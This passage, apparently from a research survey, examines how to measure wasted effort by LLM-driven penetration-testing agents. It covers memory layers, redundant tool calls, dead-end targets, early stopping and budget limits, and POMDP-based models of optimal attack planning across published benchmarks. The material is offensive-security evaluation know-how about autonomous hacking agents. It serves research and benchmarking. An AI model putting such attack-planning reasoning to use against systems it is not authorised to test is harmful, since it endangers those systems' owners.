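In the older system, the memory layer adds a summary of confirmed findings and dead ends to the model's input, and the model updates this summary in an extra call each cycle. The researchers tested it only on Metasploitable 2, with five runs in each condition. The system solved the machine in an average of 2.4 cycles with or without the memory layer, but the layer nearly tripled the average reasoning time per cycle, from 99.3 to 286.6 seconds. Every run with the memory layer was slower than every run without it. A run of two or three cycles is also unlikely to fill a forty-message conversation, so the model probably hadn't lost any earlier findings.

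These results show that a memory layer can have drawbacks when memory isn't failing. As Lovelace and colleagues note, they do not show that memory is unimportant. A layer that prevents forgetting can help only if the target takes long enough for the agent to forget something, and none of the three machines did. The results are therefore compatible with Deng and colleagues' claim that the external memory in PentestGPT-V2 prevents the forgetting that derails long attacks.

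### Many returns on a longer target

The researchers also ran the newer system three times on Enigma, a machine from the training site Hack The Box that takes a much longer chain of steps to break into. They used a newer model, Claude Opus 5, left the memory layer off and allowed 60 decisions per run. All three runs failed.

Each run contained 56 to 59 tasks, including one discovery task, 24 to 26 enumeration tasks (listing in detail what a service offers), and 27 to 32 tests of possible weaknesses. The final records of two runs contain no exploit attempts, and the third run's record contains four, none of which gave the agent a foothold. In one run, the agent had chosen an exploit task before the target crashed, but the restart removed that task from the record.

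The strict count was again zero, while the loose count was 20 to 25 per run. All of these returns were to the two surfaces that Enigma exposes. No two tasks had the same objective, and each followed new evidence. Lovelace and colleagues conclude that the Supervisor was subdividing services it already knew about and had not forgotten them. An agent that had lost a result would probably have asked for it again. A count of identical objectives could miss a repeated request that was worded differently, but the manual review reduces that risk.

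The difference between at most 4 returns on Bob and 20–25 on Enigma is smaller relative to the number of tasks, because the Enigma runs had about six times as many tasks as a typical Bob run. Four returns in nine tasks would be 44%, and 20–25 returns in 56–59 tasks is 34–45%. Enigma also had only two surfaces to examine, so almost any further exploration had to be a return. The loose count alone is therefore not evidence of waste. The stronger evidence is that so many examinations of two surfaces led to so few attempts to exploit them.

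Nobody has yet published a run on Enigma with the memory layer enabled. The researchers call this the obvious next experiment. If the agent was subdividing its work rather than forgetting it, the layer should make little difference.

### Redone work in the older system

The older system lost track of its earlier work in at least one run. The researchers read the records of its three failed runs, one on Bob and two on Tr0ll. For roughly the first two-thirds of one Tr0ll run, the agent re-examined the remote login service and reanalysed a file of captured network traffic as though it had not done so before. The researchers counted at least three cases of lost context.

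The agent then found an address inside a program. The address was a path on the web server, but the agent treated it as a location in the computer's memory and spent the rest of the run tracing the program in a debugger. The researchers therefore blame the final failure on misinterpretation, not forgetting. That fairly describes how the run ended, but the redone work still took up much of the run. This is the clearest case in the study where a memory layer might have saved effort, but the researchers never tested the layer with the older system on Tr0ll.

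In the two other failures, the agent fixated on one approach, which a count of identical commands mostly misses. On Bob, it gained a foothold, then spent about six cycles on variations of one method for getting administrator rights. In the other Tr0ll run, it found a folder containing a file whose name was the password, but it tried the file's contents instead and then guessed passwords for about ten cycles.

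Each combination of system, target and condition in the study had one to five runs. The two versions of PentestGPT also differ in model, design and memory, so the comparison cannot show why the older one redid work and the newer one apparently did not.

### Asking a model to find redundant calls

Neither the strict nor the loose count shows whether the 20–25 returns on Enigma were worth making. Judging that requires reading them, and researchers studying other kinds of agents have used a language model to do this.

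*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to label a tool call redundant if the agent could have deleted it or merged it into a neighbouring call. The judge reviewed 221 runs in which two sizes of Qwen3.5 answered research questions with tools such as web search. It found redundant calls in 82.8% of the runs and labelled 68.0% of all calls removable.

These figures include much more than repeats, because the judge also flagged irrelevant searches, needless checks of a confirmed fact, and single jobs split into several calls. Of the 183 runs with any redundancy, 116 (63.4%) contained repeated calls. Those 116 runs gave the wrong answer 68.1% of the time, compared with 42.2% for runs containing calls that merely added nothing new. The groups overlap, and an agent stuck on a hard question is likely to repeat itself, so the repeats may not have caused the errors.

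The test is easy to apply to penetration testing, but it relies on hindsight. In the run of 20 actions, a judge could delete the same 13 that did not advance the attack, including the first search of server A, which the agent had good reason to make. The merging part of the test would also penalise an agent for scanning machines one by one.

Ye and colleagues checked the judge against a fixed rule in a later set of 7,964 calls. The rule flags a call if it uses the same tool as an earlier call and the two share at least 80% of the words in their arguments and at least 90% of the words in their outputs. The judge labelled 99.8% of the 1,307 flagged calls removable, which suggests it is reliable on obvious repeats. But it also labelled roughly 2,500 calls from the untrained model alone as removable, so the rule can confirm at most about half of the judge's labels, and the rest are the ones that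 depend most on judgement.

*MEMTRACK* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) asked a judge the narrower question of whether each call was equivalent to an earlier one or already covered by it. The agents were answering questions about a software team's messages, tickets and code. About 21% of GPT-5's calls and 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were redundant by this definition. In one run, the agent opened the same ticket on its 8th and 25th calls. Adding memory tools raised the rates by less than one percentage point and did not significantly improve the answers. Extra memory brought no clear benefit with PentestGPT either, but in *MEMTRACK* there was repetition for it to prevent.

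The instructions to this judge partly contradict the definition. For example, the judge is supposed to count listing all tickets as redundant if the agent has already opened one, even though the list contains many tickets the agent has not seen. The judge is also supposed to accept a natural progression from general to specific, although that is the order in which an earlier call is most likely to cover a later one. In a penetration test, a judge following these instructions could penalise an agent for scanning one machine and then the whole network, even though the second scan would reveal all the other machines. The judge also isn't instructed to check whether the agent's access changed between the two calls.

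Applying a rule first reduces how much a judge has to read. *CANDID* (2026), which describes a method for getting computer-use agents out of loops, starts with a rule that deliberately flags too many possible repeats. A model then decides whether the run has really stalled. For penetration tests, the loose count could serve as the first stage. On Enigma, a judge would then examine 20 to 25 returns per run instead of every pair of tasks.

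## How much effort goes into dead ends and failed exploits?

An agent can waste effort without repeating itself. It may work carefully on a server that has no usable flaw, or it may attack a vulnerable server too clumsily to succeed. Both cases leave a failed exploit in the trajectory, but the agent should move on in the first case and try again in the second. In one comparison of four systems, each spent between 39% and 79% of its rounds on tasks it failed. Such figures are hard to interpret because they also depend on how soon each system gives up.

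### Bad targets and bad attempts

An evaluator has to judge the target and the attempt separately. A target is exploitable if some attack would work from the agent's current position. An attempt is good if it would have worked on a target that had the flaw it was meant to exploit. A good attempt on a target without that flaw rules the flaw out, but a bad attempt on an exploitable target may lead the agent to rule out a server it could have entered. Most of the tasks that Singer and colleagues classed as wrongly implemented are probably bad attempts in this sense.

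*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes a test network of 8 decoys and 12 machines with real flaws, which makes it possible to tell dead ends from failed exploits. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, could break into at most 4 of the 12 flawed machines. At least 16 of the 20 machines therefore led nowhere for this agent, but only the 8 decoys were dead ends, because the rest had flaws it failed to exploit.

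Without such knowledge, an evaluator depends on the log, and a line that reads "exploit failed" is not enough:

| What the log should record | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|
| The full command and its complete output | Whether the tool ran correctly |
| The flaw the agent was aiming at and the target's software version | Whether the flaw could have been there |
| The agent's access and credentials at the time | Whether the attack could have worked from that position |
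| Any sign that the attack reached the flawed code, such as a crash | Whether the attempt missed completely or nearly worked |
| Why work on the target ended and how much budget was left | Whether the agent gave up or ran out of budget |

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) uses several of these distinctions to sort failed runs. In some, the agent's code runs but never reaches the vulnerable part of the system. In others, the agent triggers the flaw but gains nothing it can use, or stops with tool calls still available. A run can fail in more than one of these ways.

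Some attempts provide no evidence about the target. *Agentic Security* (2026) recommends recording an attempt as "unscoreable" if it ended in an error or the model's provider blocked it. If these attempts were logged as failures, a network timeout would count as evidence that a server is safe.

Even a complete log rarely proves that a target cannot be exploited. The evaluator can check this most directly by running a known working exploit against the same target from the agent's position. If the exploit succeeds, the agent's attempt was at fault. Without a known working exploit, the evaluator still doesn't know whether the target can be exploited.

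### Three measures of dead-end effort

Once the log contains this information, an evaluator can calculate three measures:

- **Unproductive share:** the explored targets that yielded nothing, divided by all explored targets.
- **Effort after the last new evidence:** the number of actions on a target after the last one that revealed something new.
- **Effort before giving up:** the number of actions on a target before the agent decides to leave it.

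In the run of 20 actions described earlier, the agent explored four machines. Two of them, Server A and the file server, yielded nothing, so the unproductive share of machines is 50%. The agent spent seven actions on Server A and four on the file server before giving up.

How much effort comes after the last new evidence depends on what counts as evidence. If only useful finds count, such as a flaw or new access, the last one on A was the break-in, and five actions followed it. If ruling out a folder also counts, only the repeated scan at the end came after the last new evidence. But counting every negative result would hide fixation on a failing exploit, because each small variation the agent tried would rule out that variation and so count as new evidence.

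Evaluators must also decide how to treat evidence that the agent overlooked. Wang and colleagues describe runs in which the flag appeared in the middle of a long output and the model left it out of its summary. Everything the agent did afterwards was unnecessary, but the agent had no record of finding the flag.

Xie and colleagues measure wasted effort as the money spent from when the agent enters a decoy until it leaves. Without a stopping rule, each decoy cost an average of $0.50. They call leaving a decoy late a "delayed abandonment" and wrongly dismissing a real target a "false reject". Evaluators should report both, because an agent can avoid every delayed abandonment by dismissing every target.

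### Forty targets at once

CTFExplorer, the environment of 40 web services described earlier, is well suited to measuring the share of effort that is unproductive because agents must choose among many targets. Rani and colleagues took its challenges from six sources, mostly hacking competitions. In their system, one agent scans for services, and teams of agents then explore several services in parallel. Within a team, agents work one after another on small budgets. Each agent reviews its progress at 50% and 80% of its budget and can ask for up to four extensions. A supervisor summarises the agent's findings and failures for the next one, and a "critic" model can suggest a change of direction once three agents have failed.

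The system declares a dead end after too many attempts without a serious enough finding. A separate language model rates the severity of findings from the logs, so a wrong rating can end work on a promising service. The rule also counts badly executed exploits against a service as much as well-executed ones.

The paper's own counts allow a check of the exploration efficiencies it prints (solved services divided by explored ones):

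| Model | Correct flags | Services explored | Efficiency, recomputed | Efficiency, printed | Redundancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 31 | 22.6% | 22.58% | 4.76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 29 | 17.2% | 17.24% | 1.62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 | 40 | 27.5% | 64.50% | 0.00% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 40 | 17.5% | 17.50% | 0.33% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 5 | 40 | 12.5% | 12.50% | 0.66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 40 | 20.0% | 21.05% | 0.00% |

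Four of the six values agree. DeepSeek's value would be correct if it had explored 38 services instead of 40. Gemini 3 Pro's is probably a mistake, since no whole number of solved services out of 40 gives 64.5%. With the corrected figure, Gemini 3 Pro still comes first, but its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 falls from 42 percentage points to 5. The paper leaves repeated runs to future work, so a lead of this size could be due to chance.

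The rest is the unproductive share, which ranges from 72.5% for Gemini 3 Pro to 87.5% for Qwen 3.5. Every service has a flag, so these are failures on solvable targets. On a network with real dead ends, even a perfect agent could have a high unproductive share. If it explored all 20 machines in the network built by Xie and colleagues, its unproductive share would be 40%.

This share counts a service that took five rounds the same as one that took 500. In a separate experiment in the same paper, Rani and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 with limits of 10, 7 and 4 agents per service, and gave each agent a larger budget when the limit was lower. Solved services took 1.2 to 1.9 agents on average, and abandoned ones took 3.8 to 9.3. Abandoned services used 68–80% of all the agents launched with GPT-5.2 and 80–94% of those launched with Claude Opus 4.5.

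These shares may be too low. The experiment lists 22 to 25 services as solved by GPT-5.2, compared with 7 correct flags in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If some of those services weren't really solved, even more of the effort was unproductive. The number of agents per abandoned service fell with the limit, from 9.3 to 5.1 to 3.8 for Claude Opus 4.5, so the experiment largely measured where the researchers had set the limit rather than when the agents would have given up.

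One solved service shows why it is hard to choose a limit. Five agents failed on it before a sixth captured the flag. The first two found and confirmed a flaw, and the next three worked out what the service's filter blocked. The critic labelled the fourth and fifth agents stuck, but the sixth succeeded using an idea from the fifth agent's run, which the critic had passed on. The five failed agents used 32 of the 36 rounds. If the system had stopped after four agents, their work would have looked like a dead end.

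### What the redundancy rate misses

The low redundancy rates in the table may understate how much work the agents repeated. Rani and colleagues define the rate as the proportion of repeated observations, and their evaluation tool records what agents choose to submit. If the rate covers only these submissions, it misses repeated scans that agents don't report. It would also miss a series of slightly different failed exploits, because a failure may give the agent nothing to submit.

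The two models with a rate of zero made the fewest submissions. Gemini 3 Pro made 169 and DeepSeek V4 Pro made 120, compared with 1,569 for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 315 rounds, apparently per service. If so, it made a submission only about once every 75 rounds, and the other rounds could contain any amount of repetition.

### Rounds on solved and failed tasks

*Staying on the Attack Path* measures effort directly. Wang and colleagues tested their own system, Intentest, and several others on web challenges with a limit of 40 rounds per task. A round is one cycle in which the system assembles the model's input, generates an action and stores the result. A failed task ended when the agent judged the goal unreachable, the scheduler removed the task as stuck, or the rounds ran out. All the systems, including Claude Code, used DeepSeek V4 Pro, so Claude Code supplied only the software around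 the model.

The success rates imply 34 tasks: 11 easy, 11 medium and 12 hard. From the averages for each level, we can work out the total effort:

| System | Tasks solved | Rounds per solved task | Rounds per failed task | Share of rounds spent on failed tasks | All rounds divided by tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentest | 30 | 7 | 34 | 39% | 11.6 |
| Claude Code | 14 | 12 | 26 | 75% | 48.9 |
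| VulnBot | 15 | 23.6 | 32.8 | 64% | 65.5 |
| Pentest-R1 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 79% | 93.3 |

Claude Code used the fewest rounds on failed tasks because it gave up early, not because it explored efficiently. It solved none of the 12 hard tasks and stopped after an average of 20.5 rounds on them, about half the limit. The other three systems averaged 31.6 to 40 rounds on the hard tasks they failed. Intentest solved nine of the hard tasks and still used fewer rounds across all 12 than Claude Code did, about 180 compared with 246.

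Claude Code's prompt may have encouraged this by allowing it to report failure after a thorough effort. Claude Code also had to count its own steps, with each independent attempt as one step, so its rounds may not be quite equivalent to those of the other systems.

Agents also spend unproductive effort on tasks they solve. When Wang and colleagues switched off the part of Intentest that recommends the next move, the system still solved the same tasks, but the average number of rounds per solved task rose from 7.2 to 10.8 at medium difficulty and from 9.4 to 18.3 on hard tasks. In one example, the agent without recommendations spent many rounds on a type of database attack that a firewall reliably detected. The unproductive share would not include these rounds because the task was solvable.

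### How stopping early and running out of budget distort averages

Many papers report average effort only for successful runs, which favours systems that solve only what they can solve quickly. Pentest-R1 needed fewer rounds per solved task than VulnBot, but more when its failures are included. VulnBot averaged 26.3 rounds on solved medium tasks and 20.7 on solved hard ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that it succeeds on hard tasks only when it finds the right path quickly, although it solved just three of them.

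Agents that make similar numbers of model calls when they succeed can also differ widely in how long they keep trying when they fail. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents two hours to turn each of 898 known flaws into a working exploit. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 102.3 model calls on the 15 it solved, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 102.0 on the 7 it solved. But over all 898, Opus 4.6 averaged 285.9 calls and Opus 4.7 only 54.0. Opus 4.7 usually stopped after far fewer calls than its successful runs took. The averages don't show whether it judged the targets unexploitable, refused to continue or stopped for some other reason.

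A budget limit creates a different problem by hiding how long the agent would have continued. On the same benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 54.7 minutes on the flaws it exploited and 102.1 minutes overall, which implies that its failed runs averaged about 112 of the 120 minutes allowed. The limit must have cut off many of these runs, so their failure is weak evidence that the targets were dead ends. In *Aftershock* (2026), a study of Android exploits, agents ran out of budget on three flaws for which people had already published working exploits.

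If a 40-round limit ends a run, the run should be recorded as "at least 40 rounds", not as 40. Suppose an agent gives up on three tasks after 10, 20 and 30 rounds, and the limit ends its runs on two more. The plain average is 28, which is too low unless the agent was about to give up on both when the limit ended them. Leaving out the two unfinished runs lowers the average further, to 20. The median of all five runs is 30, however long the two unfinished runs would have lasted.

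Dividing all rounds by the number of solved tasks avoids the bias towards successful runs, but the result still depends on the round limit. Every failed run of Pentest-R1 reached the 40-round limit. If the limit were 80 and no more tasks were solved, the result could rise from 93.3 to about 167 rounds per solved task.

The choice of limit also determines which successes are lost. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025) tested GPT-5 on the 104 XBOW challenges. The median time was 96 seconds for the 80 it solved and 509 seconds for the rest. The paper suggests stopping after about 40 tool calls, since 95% of the solved challenges needed no more than that. This rule would save effort on many failures but lose about four of the 80 successes. The paper acknowledges that the long runs may simply reflect harder challenges, so the rule would probably lose more successes on a harder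 set.

### From endless adjustment to early stopping

In 2024, agents often seemed to get stuck on a failing exploit. *AutoPT* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 20 known web vulnerabilities. When an irrelevant exploit returned a "not found" error, the agent kept changing the exploit's encoding or parameter order instead of trying another exploit. According to the paper, even junior human testers move on after one or two failures.

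AutoPT limits the number of attempts on each vulnerability before selecting another. The AutoPT paper reports that the system raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 22% to 41%, although the paper's results for individual vulnerabilities average 37%. AutoPT also divides the test into stages, so the gain cannot be credited to the limit alone.

Wu and colleagues found that the same agents also gave up too soon, in 65 of 86 failed runs (76%) when GPT-4o worked in a simple loop and in 40 of 96 (42%) when it kept a tree of tasks. One run could have several faults, so an agent might fixate on one exploit and then abandon the whole test.

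Agents still fixate, as the stalled PentestGPT runs in the previous section show. *Agentic Security* also describes a scan that normally took less than an hour but ran for six hours because nobody had set a limit. But newer agents often stop with most of their budget left. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) gave two models up to 2,000 turns (model responses) to exploit each of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chromium-based browsers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stopped on its own in 96.7% of its runs, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro did so in 92.7%.

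Kang and colleagues then had a program tell the models to continue whenever they stopped, and summarise the history when it grew too long. They scored each run on 16 capabilities, from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker wants. DeepSeek's average score rose from 3.07 to 4.90 and MiMo's from 3.02 to 5.39. The tasks involve a single program instead of a network, but the results show that an agent may still be able to make progress on a target it has abandoned.

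The models' own verdicts about what was impossible were also unreliable. When DeepSeek judged a capability impossible, it achieved that capability later in the same run 10.6% of the time, compared with 13.7% for MiMo. More of these verdicts may have been wrong, because failing to achieve a capability during a run does not prove that it was impossible.

Making agents continue also wastes turns. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. By then, 41.9% of its turns were further attempts to stop, in which it used no tools.

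## How much exploration off the path is unavoidable?

An agent that cannot see the network has to spend some effort off the path, as with the two web servers on the Equifax-like network. This necessary exploration can account for much of the off-path share. If one of 10 equally likely machines leads to the goal, and an attacker who knew which one would need seven actions, a perfect searcher without that knowledge would still spend 39% of its expected actions off the path. With 50 machines, the figure would be 78%.

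### Planning an attack without a map

Researchers had studied attack planning for years before people began using language models for it. *Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) classifies models of attack planning by how they treat the attacker's uncertainty. In the simplest kind, the planner receives a complete description of the network and its software, and only has to find the lowest-weight path through a graph. Core Security has sold a tool based on this idea since 2010. An attacker with complete knowledge would have no reason to take an off-path action, so an evaluator who reports the share of an agent's actions that are off the path is comparing the agent with this ideal attacker.

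A more realistic model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013), in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, apply it to penetration testing. It has seven parts:

- **S**, the possible states, which cover the machines the attacker controls and the software on the others
- **A**, the actions, which are scans, exploits and giving up
- **O**, the observations an action can return
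- **T**, the probability that an action turns one state into another
- **Z**, the probability of each observation after an action
- **r**, the reward for each captured machine, minus the cost of each action
- **b₀**, the initial belief, which assigns a probability to every state

The attacker never sees the state, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state, and updates it after every observation. In this version of the model, the result of a scan or exploit depends only on how the target is set up, so the attacker can rule out every set-up that contradicts the result and scale up the probabilities of the rest. Under the best plan, the attacker chooses each action based on its current belief to maximise the expected total reward.

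Such a plan does well on average across all the networks the attacker might be facing. An evaluator judges it only on the actual network, so some of its actions will look useless.

In this model, the best plan never includes a strict repeat, because the same exploit on the same target always gives the same result. Hoffmann also describes a simpler model, in which an exploit has a fixed chance of success each time it is tried. There, an attacker who kept retrying an exploit would eventually succeed, even if the target didn't have the flaw. To rule this out, Hoffmann allows each exploit only once per target. Real targets can be less consistent, and Hoffmann accepts that the outcome of some exploits depends on what else the machine is running at the time.

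### When a failed probe is worth its cost

Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann work through an attack on a single machine. The attacker has two exploits, one for an antivirus program and one for a management program, and a memory protection feature would block both. Capturing the machine adds 100 to the attacker's score, and every action subtracts 10. After a scan shows that the antivirus program is present, the management exploit has about a 20% chance of success. Its expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so it is worth trying.

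Now suppose the attacker tries the antivirus exploit first and it fails. The failure suggests that the protection is on, which lowers the other exploit's chance of success to about 5%. Its expected value falls to 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5, so the best plan is to drop this line of attack. The failed exploit gained no access, but it gave the attacker a good reason to skip the second one.

The value of information is the expected result of the best plan with it minus that of the best plan without it. A probe is worth making if this value outweighs its drawbacks. Information that cannot change a decision has no value, so the attacker in the example should scan a program's port only if it might go on to use the exploit for that program.

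*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) specifies a small attack problem that illustrates the trade-off between scanning a machine first and exploiting it at once. A scan has a reward of −0.5, detects 85% of vulnerable machines and wrongly flags 10% of secure ones. A successful exploit has a reward of 20 and a failed one −5. Suppose that the exploit always works on a vulnerable machine, that the attacker can scan only once, and that later rewards count as much as early ones. If p is the probability that the machine is vulnerable, exploiting it at once has an expected reward of 25p − 5. Scanning first, and attacking only if the scan reports a flaw, has an expected reward of 17.5p − 1.

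| Chance that the machine is vulnerable | Exploit at once | Scan first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3.75 | −0.13 | Leave it alone |
| 10% | −2.50 | 0.75 | Scan |
| 30% | 2.50 | 4.25 | Scan |
| 50% | 7.50 | 7.75 | Scan |
| 80% | 15.00 | 13.00 | Exploit |

At 30%, about two-thirds of the scans find nothing, and the attacker moves on. A count of off-path actions would include most of these scans, yet scanning first raises the expected result by 1.75.

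Some penetration-testing agents already use a rule of this kind. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) describes a planner that keeps observing while observation is worth more than exploitation, which the paper says is the case when uncertainty is high. The table shows that uncertainty alone is not enough to decide. An attacker is equally uncertain at 10% and at 90%, but it should scan at 10% and exploit at once at 90%, where exploiting is worth 17.5 and scanning first is worth 14.75.

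Language models can undervalue information. Chattopadhayay and Halder tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Opening the correct door gains 10 points, and opening the wrong one loses 100. In all 40 games, the model opened a door after listening once. It chose correctly in 32 games (80%), and its average score was −12. When a separate program gave it the exact probabilities, it listened another 1.45 times on average, chose correctly in 95% of games and achieved a positive score. The extra listening didn't bring the model closer to either door, so a simple count of steps would have made the more successful games look less efficient.

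A failed probe is useful only if the agent remembers the result. *LAMB* (2026), a study of agents in simulated worlds, notes that written summaries typically record that an action took place but often omit whether or why it failed.

### One useful machine among many

In the simplest case, an agent has n candidates to try, such as machines, services or techniques. Exactly one is exploitable, and each is equally likely to be the one. A perfect searcher never tries the same candidate twice and stops when it succeeds. The exploitable candidate is equally likely to be at any position in the search order, so the number of failures is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n − 1. The necessary exploration is therefore (n − 1)/2 failures on average.

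The run of 20 actions in the earlier sections contained seven that advanced the attack. If every attack needs seven such actions, including the successful attempt, and each failure takes one action, a perfect searcher gets these results:

| Candidates | Expected failures | Expected total actions | Off-path share of expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 7% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 39% |
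| 50 | 24.5 | 31.5 | 78% |
| 100 | 49.5 | 56.5 | 88% |

The searcher is equally skilled in every row. If it needed three actions instead of one to rule out each candidate, its off-path share with 10 candidates would be 66%. The 47–90% that Singer and colleagues found therefore doesn't by itself measure skill. The candidates in their study were mostly techniques rather than machines, and nobody has estimated how many plausible ones the agents faced.

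The average share also depends on the method of averaging. With 10 candidates, the share in a single run can range from 0% to 56%. Pooling the actions of many runs gives 39%, but calculating each run's share and averaging the shares gives 35%, because short, lucky runs then count as much as long ones.

Necessary exploration also depends on when the agent learns that it has chosen wrongly. Suppose an attack has three stages with 10 candidates each. If the agent learns at every stage whether its choice worked, it fails 3 × 4.5 = 13.5 times on average. If it learns only at the end whether all three choices were right, it has to search 1,000 combinations and fails 499.5 times on average. A tool that narrows the search also reduces necessary exploration. With 10 candidates, a scan that shows which five include the right one takes one action and saves an average of 2.5, because it cuts the expected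 failures from 4.5 to 2.

### When candidates differ in cost and likelihood

Real candidates are rarely equal. Sarraute, Richarte and Lucángeli Obes (2013), in *An Algorithm to Find Optimal Attack Paths in Nondeterministic Scenarios*, consider exploits that would all give access to the same machine. Exploit k costs tₖ and succeeds with probability pₖ, independently of the others, and the attacker stops at the first success. In the order 1, 2, 3 and so on, the expected cost is

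t₁ + (1 − p₁)t₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)t₃ + …

They prove that the attacker minimises this by trying exploits in descending order of pₖ/tₖ, the ratio of success probability to cost. For two exploits, trying the first before the second has an expected cost of t₁ + (1 − p₁)t₂, and the reverse order has an expected cost of t₂ + (1 − p₂)t₁. The first order has the lower expected cost exactly when p₁/t₁ is larger than p₂/t₂.

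Suppose one exploit has a 20% chance of working and takes 1 unit of effort, while another has a 50% chance and takes 10 units. The ratios of probability to effort are 0.2 and 0.05, so the agent should try the 20% exploit first. The expected effort is then 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.0, compared with 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 10.5 in the reverse order. The chance that at least one works is 60% either way. An evaluator who reads the trajectory without considering effort might call the best plan a mistake, because it starts with the exploit that is less likely to work.

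The paper extends the rule to lines of attack with several steps, which shows when a preliminary check is worthwhile. Suppose an exploit takes 10 units of effort and has a 40% chance of success. A check that takes 1 unit shows whether the target runs the right version of the software. It does half the time, and the exploit then works in 80% of cases. Checking first lowers the expected effort from 10 units to 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, and the chance of success is still 40%, even though half of the checks end the line of attack at once.

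The rule assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, but in the antivirus example, one failure made another more likely. In such cases, the attacker has to revise the probabilities after every result, as in a POMDP. The simple order is still best if exactly one candidate is right and each attempt settles whether its candidate is right.

### From necessary to avoidable exploration

With an estimate of necessary exploration, an evaluator can define the rest:

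avoidable exploration = observed off-path cost − expected off-path cost of the best plan

The best plan may use only information the agent could have known. The difference between the agent's exploration off the path and the best plan's excludes repeats and failed executions on the path, so the evaluator has to add those separately.

In the run, 11 of the agent's 20 actions were off the path, seven on server A and four on the file server. If the agent knew that any password file would be in a standard folder, it could rule out A with three actions: a scan, a break-in and one look. The best plan has an even chance of starting with A, so on average it includes 1.5 off-path actions there. It includes none on the file server, because the password on B is for the database. Avoidable exploration is therefore 11 − 1.5 = 9.5 actions.

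That figure includes some bad luck. Once the agent had started with A, three of its actions there were justified and eight were not. An agent that started with B and made no mistakes would score 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, as if it had done better than the best plan. A single run therefore cannot show how much exploration was avoidable. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), a paper on evaluating penetration-testing agents, recommends reporting the mean and standard deviation over repeated runs, but notes that this is often infeasible.

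The number of runs an evaluator needs depends on the size of the search. For a perfect searcher, the number of failed actions has a standard deviation of 2.9 with 10 candidates and 14.4 with 50. Estimating the average to within two actions, with 95% confidence, therefore takes about 8 runs with 10 candidates and about 200 with 50.

To measure avoidable exploration, the evaluator should also move the useful machine between runs. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) keeps the target, prompt, surrounding software and model constant over 100 runs per model. This design shows how much an agent varies, but the flaw is in the same place every time, so an agent that always starts with the lowest network address would have the same good or bad luck in all 100 runs.

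As with the off-path share, agents that give up early look better than they are. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) deals with this by scoring every failure as zero. For successes, its efficiency ratio is the theoretical minimum number of exploration turns divided by the number used. But if the evaluator sets the minimum at one lucky attempt, a perfect searcher with 10 candidates scores only 29% on average, so it is better to compare the agent's turns with the number the best plan would be expected to take.

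*LAMB* identifies redundant actions without calculating a best plan. An action is redundant if, given what the agent had already observed and the rules of the environment, it neither advances a remaining subgoal nor resolves an uncertainty that matters to the task. An evaluator can apply this test to a single run, and the first search of server A doesn't count as redundant. But the test ignores how much effort an action takes, so an agent that resolves every uncertainty in the most laborious way would have no redundant actions.

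### Whose probabilities?

The best plan depends on the initial belief, and two reasonable evaluators may disagree about it. Suppose an agent must find the right machine among 50, one of which is called "backup-admin". If the name means nothing, the best plan averages 24.5 failures. If the name gives that machine a 50% chance of being the right one, the best plan tries it first and averages 12.5. An agent that averages 24.5 failures therefore wastes no actions under the first belief and 12 per run under the second.

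There is no settled way to choose. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann start from what the previous test found and estimate which programs users have updated since. They call this estimate the main weakness of their test scenario. Core Security measured how often its exploits worked by running all of them every night in a laboratory with more than 748 virtual machines, but a customer's network may have a different mix of software. Hoffmann suggests using the results of common scanning scripts and calls the general question "still wide open".

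Test networks add another difficulty because their designers often choose unusual flaws on purpose. *MazeRunner* describes an attack on a practice machine called Garfield that required a rare technique. The agent focused on well-known attacks and never tried the right one, which the paper attributes to the model's bias towards common methods. On an ordinary company network, though, it is probably right to try common attacks first. Whether the agent explored too much on Garfield therefore depends on whether the evaluator's probabilities describe real networks or test networks.

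Even with agreed probabilities, finding the best plan for a whole network is hard. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann solve a POMDP for each machine separately and combine the results. On networks of up to six machines, where they could also solve the whole problem at once, the combined plans were about 2% worse on average and 14% worse at most. The method took less than 37 seconds even with about 100 machines and 100 exploits. *MazeRunner* objects that such models are brittle on real targets because they need a structured description of the environment. This is less of a problem for evaluation, because evaluators who built the test network can write that description themselves.

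### Is broad exploration a merit?

*MazeRunner* also rejects the idea that an ideal run goes straight to the goal. It argues that counting completed subtasks overlooks "incorrect yet meaningful attack branches", which show that an agent can look for alternatives. It treats a flawless first attempt as a strong sign that the solution was in the model's training data. The researchers had seen models recognise older practice machines and quickly recall how to solve them.

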